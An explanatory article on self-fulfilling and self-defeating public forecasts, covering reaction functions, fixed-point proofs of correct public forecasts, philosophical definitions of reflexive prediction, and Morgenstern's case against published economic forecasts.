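# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts and the fixed-point theorems of social science

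## Forecasts that reach the people they describe

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are predictions about human behaviour that change the behaviour once people hear them. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it helps make it true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails. It is self-defeating if publishing it helps make it false, as when a warning of traffic jams keeps drivers at home and the roads stay clear. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s over whether anyone can publish a correct forecast to people who will act on it, and computer scientists have recently joined the debate. The best-known answer, from 1954, uses fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function must map at least one point to itself.

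A forecast of traffic jams in Los Angeles defeated itself in July 2011, when the authorities closed ten miles of Interstate 405 for a weekend so that contractors could demolish half of a bridge. The freeway carries more than half a million vehicles on a typical summer weekend. The mayor promised "an absolute nightmare", journalists wrote of congestion reaching the Mexican border, 150 miles away, and the expected jam became known as Carmageddon. *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) compared that weekend's traffic with the average of four ordinary summer weekend days. Traffic fell by 30% to 43% on two freeways that cross the I-405, where diverted cars would be expected, and volumes dropped as far as 50 miles away. Most people had cancelled their trips, and few had switched to public transport, since ridership on the bus route beside the closed stretch also fell, by more than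 20%.

Some of that fall would have happened without any forecast, because a closed road deters drivers by itself. A second closure in 2012, for the other half of the bridge, gives a rough check. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported in *For second 405 Freeway closure, less-dire traffic message goes out* that officials had toned down their warnings. This time, the change in traffic on the crossing freeways ranged from a fall of about 20% to a rise of 3%, and traffic on nearby surface streets rose. The comparison is imperfect because drivers in 2012 also remembered how empty the roads had been the year before. Still, the closures were much alike, and drivers changed their plans less when the warnings were milder.

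Before the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026, Spain's traffic authority expected up to 1.5 million extra road trips, according to *Pulling over to watch the solar eclipse in Spain could get you a hefty fine* (Méndez, 2026). *¿Vas a viajar para ver el eclipse?* (Gonzàlez, 2026) reported that the authority also asked drivers to stagger their journeys home, so it plainly hoped that people would react. Anyone who read about the crowds and stayed at home altered the traffic, but nobody could alter the eclipse by reading the astronomers' timetable. Merton drew the same contrast between a bank and Halley's comet in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

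Whether a forecast can change its outcome depends on whether people's responses to it can affect that outcome, which does not exactly match the division between nature and society. A forecast of rain does not change tomorrow's rain, but Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, counts climate forecasts among the predictions that affect what they predict, because governments base policy on them and the policies affect later weather. A forecast of how many forty-year-olds a country will have next year is about people, but it will hardly change the number.

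### The reaction function and its graph

A forecast is public if the forecaster announces it to the people whose behaviour it concerns, and private if those people never learn of it. A road engineer making a private forecast of traffic has to work out what will happen if drivers hear no forecast. If the engineer plans to broadcast the forecast on the radio, the task is to work out what will happen once drivers hear a particular number, and the result may depend on which number they hear.

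The reaction function R(P) gives the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes the forecast P. A public forecast P* is correct when R(P*) = P*, meaning that it comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point of R.

Suppose a radio station forecasts a delay of P minutes on a main road, where P is from 0 to 100, and the actual delay is then R(P) = 60 − P/2 minutes. If the station forecasts no delay, drivers crowd onto the road and wait 60 minutes. If it forecasts 100 minutes, most of them stay away and the rest wait 10. Suppose also that the delay would be 50 minutes with no announcement. Then 50 is the correct private forecast, but publishing it would reduce the delay to 35. The correct public forecast is 40, because R(40) = 60 − 20 = 40.

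The relation is easiest to see on a square graph, with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both on the same scale. Along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. A published forecast is therefore correct wherever the curve of R meets the diagonal. Everywhere else, the vertical gap between the two lines is the size of the error. The forecast is too low where the curve lies above the diagonal and too high where it lies below.

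A falling curve means people move away from the forecast. Road traffic is the standard example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a navigation service that draws drivers onto a route by predicting light traffic there. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, uses the term "hermits" for people like the driver who takes route B because they expect most others to take route A. Their opposites, the "trackers", do what they expect others to do, like depositors who keep their money in a bank as long as they think other depositors will. A population of trackers produces a rising curve, which means people move towards the forecast.

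Moving towards a forecast is not the same as making it come true. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) contains a simple formula for a rising curve. Let p be the probability that an event would have if nobody published anything, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly people follow the forecast. The probability after publication is then

R(P) = αP + (1 − α)p.

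With p at 60% and α at one half, publishing a forecast of 80% raises the true probability to 70%, so the forecast is still too high. The only correct public forecast is 60%, the same as the private one. The curve lies along the diagonal only when α reaches 1, and then any forecast is correct.

Curves can also bend, as in the same paper's formula for elections where a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The race tightens as the published probability approaches 0% or 100%. If a candidate would win with probability 90% without a published forecast, then under this formula publishing 90% lowers the probability to about 64%. To be right after publication, a forecaster has to publish about 78%. The candidate's curve rises until the forecast reaches 50%, then falls, and it crosses the diagonal only once, at about 78%.

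The curve for the eclipse is flat because publishing a forecast doesn't change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls such targets "forecast-invariant". A flat line crosses the diagonal exactly once, so there is one correct forecast, whether or not it is published.

### Why an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal

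All the curves above meet the diagonal somewhere. The same is true of any reaction function whose forecasts and outcomes lie between 0 and 100, provided its curve runs without a break from the left edge of the square to the right edge. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the outcome cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100 and the outcome cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If it doesn't meet the diagonal at either edge, it starts above and ends below, so it must cross somewhere in between.

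Let g(P) = R(P) − P, the outcome minus the forecast. Then g(0) is at least zero and g(100) is at most zero. If R is continuous (unbroken), so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g equals zero at some P* from 0 to 100, which means R(P*) = P*.

The argument works for any slope, so people may move toward the forecast, away from it, or toward it at some values and away from it at others. It does require the curve to be continuous and the outcome to be bounded. A curve that jumps can get from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. Without bounds, the outcome could always be ten units higher than the forecast, which would give a line parallel to the diagonal that never meets it. Vote shares and probabilities are bounded by definition, but bounds on a price need to be justified.

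The argument also does not show how many correct forecasts there are. There is exactly one if any change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than a fixed fraction, below one, of that change. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a world that "dampens" the influence of the prediction. The road with R(P) = 60 − P/2 is an example, because each extra minute in the forecast reduces the delay by only half a minute.

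Most real forecasts contain more than one number. A traffic bulletin may cover twenty roads, and the forecaster cannot settle them one at a time, because the figure for one road pushes drivers onto another. The bulletin is then a point in a twenty-dimensional cube, and the delays that follow it are another point in the same cube. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set in a finite-dimensional space into itself has at least one fixed point. A closed set includes its own boundary, and a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. The cube meets these conditions, so at least one bulletin comes true on all twenty roads at once, provided that the delays have an upper limit and respond to the bulletin without jumps.

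### Calibration and squared error

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability forecast was correct, since a candidate with a 78% chance of winning may still lose. Forecasters therefore use measures that cover many cases, such as calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the events they gave a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability. If the forecaster publishes the probabilities, calibration depends on what happens after publication, so it is the natural version of R(P) = P for repeated forecasts.

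The other common measure is squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If the forecast is calibrated, its average squared error is 0.21.

Two forecasters can both be calibrated but have different average squared errors. In a town where it rains on half the days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average squared error of 0.25. A better-informed neighbour who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated, has an error of 0.09.

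### Existence, discovery and value

People who ask whether social events are predictable often treat three questions as one: whether a correct public forecast exists, whether anyone can find it, and whether it is good to publish it.

The dispute began over whether accurate public forecasts can exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that, for the economy, they are in general impossible. Herbert Simon, for elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, for prices, replied with fixed-point proofs that they can exist. The old worry was an infinite regress of corrections. On the road above, the forecaster publishes 50 and gets 35, corrects the forecast to 35 and gets 42.5, corrects it again and gets 38.75, and is wrong every time. These corrections approach 40, but the proofs do not rely on this. The philosopher Roger Buck thought they did,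 and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, answered that he had misunderstood the theorem.

The difference matters when the reaction is steeper. Let R(P) = 90 − 1.25P, with the delay never falling below zero. The forecast of 40 is still correct. But if a forecaster starts at 50 and keeps replacing the forecast with the delay it produces, the corrections lead away from 40. They give 27.5, then about 56, then about 20, and eventually alternate between 0 and 90 forever.

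Finding the fixed point is therefore a separate task, which the 1954 papers left open. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model the forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and may never learn it. In Los Angeles in 2011, for example, nobody knew how drivers would respond to a threat of gridlock. By 2012 officials had seen one response, but the experience had also changed what drivers believed, so R had probably changed too. Perdomo is more hopeful, and proves that a forecaster who can publish many forecasts and observe the outcomes can efficiently arrive at calibrated ones without knowing R beforehand.

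A forecast's accuracy does not settle whether publishing it does good, because that depends on the consequences. The forecast of severe congestion on the I-405 was false, but it spared the city a jam. An accurate forecast of moderate congestion would have left more people sitting in traffic. But Taylor and Wachs warn that the public learns from such scares to discount the next one.

A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still have reason to avoid the correct forecast. In the formula for the rising curve, if an event has a 50% chance without a published forecast and the public follows forecasts closely (α = 7/8), the only correct public forecast is 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 90% instead, the probability rises to 85%. The forecast is then wrong by five points, but its expected squared error is only 0.13, because the announcement has made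 the event easier to predict. If the event is a bank failure, the forecaster has improved the expected score by making the failure more likely.

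## What makes a prophecy self-fulfilling or self-defeating

### False beliefs that come true

Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in his 1948 essay, which starts from a sentence by the American sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton called this the Thomas theorem, though it is a maxim, not a mathematical theorem. People act on what they believe about a situation, so even a mistaken belief has real effects. Merton was interested in the case where those effects make the mistaken belief true.

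His example is an invented bank, the Last National, which is solvent and thriving in 1932. One Wednesday its president finds factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although the factories do not usually pay wages until Saturday. The workers have heard a rumour that the bank is insolvent. Their queue alarms other depositors, whose withdrawals alarm still more, and within two days the rumour is true. If the depositors had believed the bank was sound, they would also have been right, so more than one forecast about the bank could have been correct.

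In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy begins with "a false definition of the situation", which leads people to behave in a new way that makes the false belief true. If the Last National had been insolvent from the start, the depositors would have been right. But once the bank has closed, a false rumour that ruined it looks the same as a true one, and anyone who spread the rumour can cite the closure as proof, a result Merton called a "reign of error".

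The requirement that the belief be false is hard to apply when no fact yet exists to contradict it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) gives the example of police who expect violence from an unruly crowd and attack it, and the crowd then fights back. It is unclear whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs therefore requires the belief to be either false or arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If the police had expected the crowd to stay peaceful, they would have held back and the crowd would have gone home.

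Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misread the cause. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, and the expectation comes true, but they know why. Biggs therefore considers this a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. The requirement suits rumours and prejudices, but it suits published forecasts less well, because a forecaster and an audience may both understand that the forecast is moving the outcome.

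Merton cared more about race than about banks. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes and accepted low wages. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers had neither jobs nor unions, and many took work from employers whose regular staff were on strike. The unionists then cited these strikebreakers as evidence for their claim. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers. He gave no figures, but this is the pattern we would expect if he was right.

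A prophecy fulfils itself only if the belief causes the behaviour, which can be hard to establish. Merton also argued that white Americans thought Black people intellectually inferior, spent little on their schooling, and then took the poor results as confirmation. Biggs asks whether whites would have spent more if only their belief about intelligence had changed. If they would still have withheld the money out of hatred or fear, the belief was only a rationalisation and did not fulfil itself. The same doubt applies to the unions, whose members had an interest in keeping out competitors whatever they believed about strikebreaking.

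Merton hoped that changing institutions would break these circles, since he did not expect education campaigns to do so. His evidence was deposit insurance. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance, along with other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance does not explain the whole drop, since many of the weakest banks had already failed, but it does remove depositors' reason to run. It flattens the reaction function, so that the chance of failure hardly depends on what people say about the bank.

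He also described a gloomy expectation that did not come true. In a Pittsburgh housing project where half the families were Black and half white, only one white resident in 25 had expected race relations to run smoothly, and five times as many had expected serious trouble. Three in four of the most apprehensive later found that the races got along fairly well.

### Jonah and Oedipus

Merton mentioned the opposite case only in a footnote to his 1948 essay, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". This kind of prediction changes people's behaviour so that the prophecy fails.

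The English logician John Venn raised the idea in the nineteenth century, before it had a name. He was responding to John Stuart Mill, who had hoped that a science of human nature might one day predict conduct as astronomy predicts the planets. Venn replied in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action* that publishing the Nautical Almanack does not move the planets, whereas publishing a forecast of people's conduct gives them a new motive. He accepted that an observer might know exactly what people will do, including how they would react to an announcement, and might safely tell a third party, but he saw a difficulty once the forecast reaches the people it is about.

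Venn's example is the biblical prophet Jonah, who announces that Nineveh will fall. The people repent and God spares the city. If Jonah had announced that they would repent and escape, they might never have repented. On this telling, each of Jonah's two possible announcements brings about the outcome that the other predicts, so neither can be right. Venn overgeneralized when he took this to be the situation of anyone who makes flat public predictions about human conduct, because many forecasts are of quantities. The radio station whose forecast of a 50-minute delay proves wrong can still forecast 40 minutes and be right.

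In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps bring the event about or prevent it. In the Greek myth, Oedipus's father, the king of Thebes, abandoned him as a baby because an oracle had said that the child would grow up to kill him. As a result, Oedipus did not recognise his father when they met, and killed him in a fight. Popper believed for a time that this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later gave up that view because he decided that expectations also play a part in biology. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled the effect with the rest of his philosophy, particularly the principle that all sciences are fundamentally one.

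### Buck, Romanos and Kopec on reflexive predictions

Philosophers of science later took up the subject under the name "reflexive predictions", which covers self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts alike. Roger Buck began in 1963 with an economist who foresees a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so there is no glut and the price may even rise. Buck laid down four conditions for calling a forecast reflexive, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out:

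1. The forecast would have had a different truth value if it had been private instead of public, or the other way round.
2. The people involved would not have held the beliefs that mattered if the forecast's publicity or secrecy had been different.
3. They believed the forecast and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least surprised the forecaster, the person who calls the forecast reflexive, or that person's audience.

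A railway timetable suggests why Buck might want the last condition, odd as it looks. A timetable comes true partly because drivers and passengers read it and act on it, yet nobody would call it a self-fulfilling prophecy. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum approved of the condition, agreeing in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963) that people who call a forecast reflexive are tacitly comparing normal conditions with disturbed ones. But the condition makes the label depend on who is surprised. The wheat forecast may be reflexive for an economist who did not foresee the growers' response and not for a colleague who did, although the growers do the same thing in both cases.

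Buck and Grünbaum disagreed about machines. Grünbaum described a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends it new instructions, after which the missile hits. He asked how this differed in principle from the case of the wheat growers. Buck answered that a missile follows instructions and has no beliefs to act on. Grünbaum replied that he had meant his example as an objection to Merton, who had said that such predictions occur only in human affairs. Buck concluded that he and Grünbaum had been talking past each other.

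Another problem for Buck is that a forecast can be public without being believed. Harel points out that the people concerned may dismiss a public forecast for a long time and then change their minds. The outcome then changes, even though the forecast was public all along.

In 1973, George Romanos proposed a simpler definition that doesn't mention belief or surprise. A forecast is reflexive if the way it is worded and spread is "a causal factor relative to the prediction's coming out true or false". Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, takes Romanos to mean that the announcement must be sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the predicted event. But an announcement can be sufficient even when the event would have happened anyway, and in that case the forecast did not make itself true.

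Harel objects that Romanos's definition is too broad. Suppose a scholar forecasts how many articles will appear in a certain group of open journals, and publishes the forecast in one of them. Without that article, the total would have been one short of the forecast. Publishing the forecast made it come true, even though nobody reacted to it.

Kopec accounts for events that would have happened anyway by comparing what happens with and without publication. A forecast is strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to change it from false to true or from true to false. On the road with R(P) = 60 − P/2, publication changes the forecast of 50 minutes from true to false and the forecast of 40 from false to true. The forecast of 40 is therefore strongly self-fulfilling, even though these drivers avoid roads where they expect long delays. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself thus depends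 on the number forecast as well as the direction in which people react.

The strong definition fails when chance affects the outcome. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, while ten others will each flip a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favor Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Smith can now win only if all ten coins favor Smith. The announcement has raised Jones's chance from about 0.1% to 99.9%, but it is not strictly sufficient to change the result, so the forecast is not strongly reflexive.

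Kopec responds by defining a wider class of weakly reflexive forecasts, whose publication changes the probability of the predicted event. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it raises that probability and self-defeating if publishing it lowers it. This is the most useful of the definitions for public forecasts because it allows for degrees. It still includes the scholar's article about articles, and almost any publication will shift some probability a little, so the interesting question is how large the shift is.

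Harel also objects to Buck, Romanos and Kopec alike that nobody can observe what would have happened if a published forecast had stayed private. Harel would instead compare a theory's record over time. The theory is self-defeating if its forecasts came true before people believed them and failed afterwards because of how people reacted to that belief. This test is practical because both records can be inspected, but it still depends on a comparison that nobody can observe. A drought, rather than the growers' reaction, might have ended the run of correct wheat forecasts, and to rule that out the economist has to estimate what the price would have been without that reaction.

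### Hard cases

Suppose a bank has hidden losses and will close within the year whatever anyone says. An economist publishes a forecast that it will close this year, depositors panic, and it closes the next day. By Romanos's definition, as Kopec reads it, the forecast fulfilled itself, since the announcement was enough to close the bank. Merton would disagree because the belief that the bank would close was true from the start. Buck and Kopec would disagree because publishing the forecast changed neither its truth nor its probability. All three seem right, but the answer depends on the forecast's wording. A forecast that the bank would close this week would have been false without the announcement, so the definitions have to be applied to the exact forecast and not to the episode as a whole.

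Suppose the bank is sound and nobody believes a forecast that it will fail by Friday, but the finance minister worries that depositors might believe it and shuts the bank on Thursday as a precaution. Harel accepts that one reader can be enough, but Harel and Buck both require that the reader believe the forecast, so neither would count it as self-fulfilling. Romanos and Kopec would. Harel also reports a middle view, held by the philosopher C. Lowe, that people must respond to the content of the forecast but need not believe it. That is probably the best place to draw the line, because it includes the minister, who acted on the content, and excludes the scholar's article, which would have added one to the total whatever number was in it.

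Warnings are also difficult because the forecaster may want to be wrong. Some decades ago, many scientists thought the snow leopard was likely to die out soon. Governments and other organisations responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared that the species was no longer endangered. Harel credits the conservation work and treats this as a clear case of a self-defeating forecast. It also meets Kopec's weak definition if the warning lowered the chance of extinction. Whether it meets Buck's fourth condition is less clear, because a conservationist who issues a warning to get this response is not surprised when it comes.

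Alternatively, the warning may never have been false. If the scientists meant that the leopard would die out unless someone acted, its survival doesn't contradict the forecast, because someone did act. Venn noticed that Jonah could have protected himself by making his prophecy conditional in this way. Anyone judging a forecaster's accuracy has to settle whether the forecaster meant the prediction to be conditional, preferably before the outcome is known.

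Finally, a forecast can change the odds without changing the result. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, a published forecast of victory raises it to 70%, and the candidate wins. The candidate might have won anyway, so we can't tell whether publication made the forecast come true. Kopec would still count the forecast as weakly self-fulfilling, even if the candidate had lost. Researchers could not detect a ten-point shift from a single election. They would need to compare many similar elections, some with a published forecast and some without.

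### Testing a theory by its published forecasts

Publishing a forecast can make it come true even when the theory behind it is worthless, so scientists can't always count a correct forecast in a theory's favour, as they usually do. Kopec opens with an economist whose worthless theory implies that a healthy bank will collapse. The economist publishes the forecast, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. Publication can also make a good theory's forecast fail. Buck's economist may have been entirely right about the price of wheat in a year when growers hear no forecast. The growers did hear the published forecast, so its failure is no evidence against the theory.

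Kopec measures such effects with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is no evidence either way if the ratio is 1. When a forecast has been published, both probabilities have to take the publication into account.

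If the forecast is strongly self-fulfilling, the predicted event is certain to follow publication whether the theory is true or false. The event has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the bank's collapse is no evidence for the economist's theory.

When a forecast is weakly self-fulfilling, the ratio can move in any direction. Kopec shows this with three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by flipping fair coins. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X, and so forecasts that X will win. Suppose first that the voters don't hear the forecast. If A votes for X, X loses only if B and C both vote for Y, so X wins with probability 3/4. If A votes for Y, X needs both other votes and wins with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so a win for X is fairly good evidence that the analyst was right about A.

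Now the analyst announces the forecast publicly, and B responds by voting for X outright. If A also votes for X, X is certain to win. If A votes for Y, the result depends on C's coin. The ratio falls to 2, so a win for X is weaker evidence than before.

Other reactions to the forecast give other ratios. Suppose A votes first, publicly. After hearing that X will win, B and C might both vote for X if A votes for Y, but flip their coins as usual if A votes for X. X then wins for certain when the hypothesis is false and only three times in four when it is true, so Kopec's ratio is 3/4 and a successful forecast is evidence against the hypothesis. Alternatively, B might copy A if A votes for X and otherwise flip a coin. This gives Kopec's highest ratio, 4, and makes success stronger evidence for the hypothesis than it would have been without the announcement.

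| Reaction to the forecast | Chance X wins if A votes for X | Chance X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio | Chance that A voted for X, given that X won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| B and C vote for X only if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| B votes for X if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

All three reactions raise X's overall chance of winning above one half, so the forecast is self-fulfilling in every case. But an analyst who knows this still can't tell whether to trust the theory more or less after a success. Failures can also mislead. If B and C both vote for X whenever A votes for Y, then X can lose only if A voted for X, so a failed forecast proves that the hypothesis was true.

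The easiest way to avoid the problem is to keep the forecast private. The wheat economist can seal it in an envelope and open it after the harvest. Once a forecast is public, a fair test requires knowing how people would react both if the theory were true and if it were false. Banking historians face this problem when they study past bank failures. According to Biggs, they check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside economic shocks could have predicted its failure. If not, they treat a self-fulfilling run as a plausible explanation. This method is indirect, since a failure may look unexplained only because the bank's books left something out.

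## Morgenstern's case against published economic forecasts

In the 1920s, businesses could subscribe to forecasts of the whole economy. The Harvard Economic Service published monthly reports built on three curves: A for speculation, B for business activity and C for money. In the past the curves had tended to turn in that order, so a turn in A was supposed to signal a coming turn in business. Oskar Morgenstern, a young Austrian economist, spent part of the decade at Harvard, where he wrote a book against such forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("economic forecasting"), published in Vienna in 1928.

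Morgenstern thought it impossible in principle to forecast the economy from theory and statistics. *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) explains that he argued partly from the poor quality of economic data. Statistical induction needs many observations made under similar conditions, and economists have few. Someone studying how booms end may have a dozen examples, each with different banks, tariffs and industries. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern also dismissed the Harvard curves because he considered an economy too complex to show such regular patterns. If these objections are sound, they apply to private forecasts as much as to public ones.

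His other objection applies only to forecasts that people hear. Any widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Better data would not help, since even a forecaster who knew everything about the economy beforehand would disturb it by publishing a forecast.

Events soon supported Morgenstern's doubts about data and method. The Harvard service did not predict the Great Depression, and neither did its counterpart in Berlin, which had suggested in 1928 that German business cycles might become calmer. But these failures don't support the rest of his case, because if the optimistic reports had any effect, they probably encouraged firms to keep spending, which would have helped the forecasts come true.

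W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor, told the university's graduate economics club a story that also fits badly with the idea that publishing a forecast makes it fail. In the summer of 1929, a statistical assistant at the service noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason for one in the state of business and worried that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source would itself hurt the markets, so he kept it out of the published report. If the story is accurate, he feared that publishing the forecast would make it come true.

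### The argument from reactions

Morgenstern's objection to public forecasts has four premises:

1. People learn of the forecast, and many of them believe it.
2. They act on it.
3. Their actions change the outcome.
4. If the forecaster allows for these actions and publishes a corrected forecast, people react to the corrected forecast too, and so on without end.

He concluded that a forecast cannot be both widely accepted and right.

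The economist Ludwig von Mises gave an example from business in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people hear in May that a boom will last until a crash in December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early. A forecaster who expects this might announce a November crash instead, but then people will sell before November.

### Holmes, Moriarty and perfect foresight

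Morgenstern illustrated the endless chain with Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, first in the 1928 book and again in a 1935 paper on perfect foresight and economic equilibrium. Fleeing Moriarty, Holmes boards a train from London to Dover, where he can take a ship to the Continent. He sees Moriarty at the station as the train pulls out. The train stops once on the way, at Canterbury.

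Holmes expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and catch him at Dover, so he gets out at Canterbury. In Doyle's story this works, and Moriarty's train rushes past. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on the train to Dover. Moriarty would then have gone to Dover after all, and their reasoning would start over. Morgenstern remarked that they might think for so long that they never acted, or that the less intelligent man might as well surrender in London because the journey would be pointless.

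Friedman quotes Morgenstern as calling this "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions". Morgenstern thought that the paradox could not be solved and that adding more people, as in any real market, made it much worse.

In 1935 Morgenstern criticized the assumption, shared by many economists, that equilibrium requires perfect foresight. An economy is in equilibrium when nobody wants to change their plans, given what everyone else is doing. Morgenstern understood "perfect" to mean unlimited, so each trader would have to foresee what every other trader would do, including how the others would respond to that trader's own actions. Anyone who could do this would already understand the economy completely, yet economists were assuming foresight in order to explain the economy.

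He then argued that the assumption contradicts itself, which *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) considers the more powerful attack. Suppose that Holmes and Moriarty both have unlimited foresight. If both plan to get out at the same station, whether Dover or Canterbury, Holmes foresees this and changes his plan. If they plan on different stations, Moriarty foresees this and changes his. No pair of plans leaves both men content, so there is no equilibrium. Morgenstern added that only an arbitrary decision, not knowledge, can end this chain of reactions, and an opponent with unlimited foresight would foresee that decision too. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are irreconcilable.

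The conclusion is too general. If Holmes and Moriarty were friends trying to meet, each could foresee the other's thoughts and neither would want to change his plan. Holmes would go to Dover because he expected Moriarty there, and Moriarty would go for the same reason. In the original story, mutual foresight rules out an equilibrium because the two men want opposite things and have only two stations to choose from.

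### Why the regress is not decisive

The argument against public forecasts also has a gap between its third premise and its conclusion. The premise is that publishing a forecast changes the outcome, but the conclusion requires that the new outcome always differ from the published forecast. In the first section's road example, publishing a forecast of 40 minutes changes the delay from 50 minutes to 40, so the forecast is still right.

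The fourth premise does not close the gap, because an endless series of corrections can approach a definite number, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 1. Each correction on that road halves the error. A forecaster who starts at 50 minutes comes within a second of the correct forecast after ten corrections, and can make them all on paper before announcing anything. Someone who knows how drivers react can skip the corrections and solve the equation P = 60 − P/2, which works even where the corrections would move further from the answer.

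In Mises's example, the corrections can end. Suppose the crash always comes one month before the forecast date. The forecaster corrects December to November, then to October, and after seven corrections reaches May, the month in which people hear the forecast. The corrections stop there because a crash can't happen in the past. If the forecaster announces in May that the crash is coming that month, everyone sells at once and the forecast is correct.

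A correct public forecast does not always exist. If someone tells both Holmes and Moriarty where Holmes will get off the train, Moriarty will go there and Holmes will choose the other station. Dover and Canterbury are the only possible stops, so either announcement would be wrong.

An economic forecaster is usually in a different position. Wheat growers who hear a price forecast are numerous, and they want to make money and don't care whether they prove the forecaster wrong. Suppose 1,000 growers with farms of equal size each choose between wheat and barley, and each has a slightly different price below which wheat is not worth planting. Each grower's choice is as abrupt as Holmes's, but a slightly lower forecast price makes only a few of them switch, which shrinks the total wheat crop by a fraction of a percent. The crowd's reaction function is therefore nearly continuous. More participants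 make the paradox milder here, not worse as Morgenstern thought, because each grower needs to know only roughly what the price will be, not what the other 999 are thinking.

This depends on the growers having different thresholds. If they all had the same one, they would switch together and the curve would jump. Some economic contests also do resemble Morgenstern's example of the train. A central bank defending its currency may face a single large speculator, with each trying to guess when the other will give up. In such cases, a definite public forecast of either side's next move may well defeat itself.

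### Marget's review and the answer from game theory

The American economist Arthur Marget reviewed *Wirtschaftsprognose* at length in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1929. Hendry and Morgan (1995) reprinted most of his review, *Morgenstern on the Methodology of Economic Forecasting*. Marget thought the book was one of the rare ones that could redirect a whole field. He admired Morgenstern for examining the assumptions that all forecasting methods shared, and for challenging the commercial and scientific institutes that were spending so much on business forecasts. He wrote that the book would deserve close attention even if its arguments turned out to be unsound. Few English-speaking economists could judge the arguments for themselves, and a translation, *Excerpts from 'Wirtschaftsprognose'* (2012), appeared only 84 years after the original.

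Morgenstern later ran one of the institutes himself, directing the Austrian Institute for Business Cycle Research from 1931 until 1938, when the Nazis dismissed him and he moved to Princeton. While still in Vienna, he gave a talk on the Holmes problem, after which the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that John von Neumann had studied the same kind of problem in a 1928 paper on parlour games. Morgenstern and von Neumann collaborated at Princeton and published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944. According to Friedman, Morgenstern saw the book as a natural outgrowth of his attack on forecasting.

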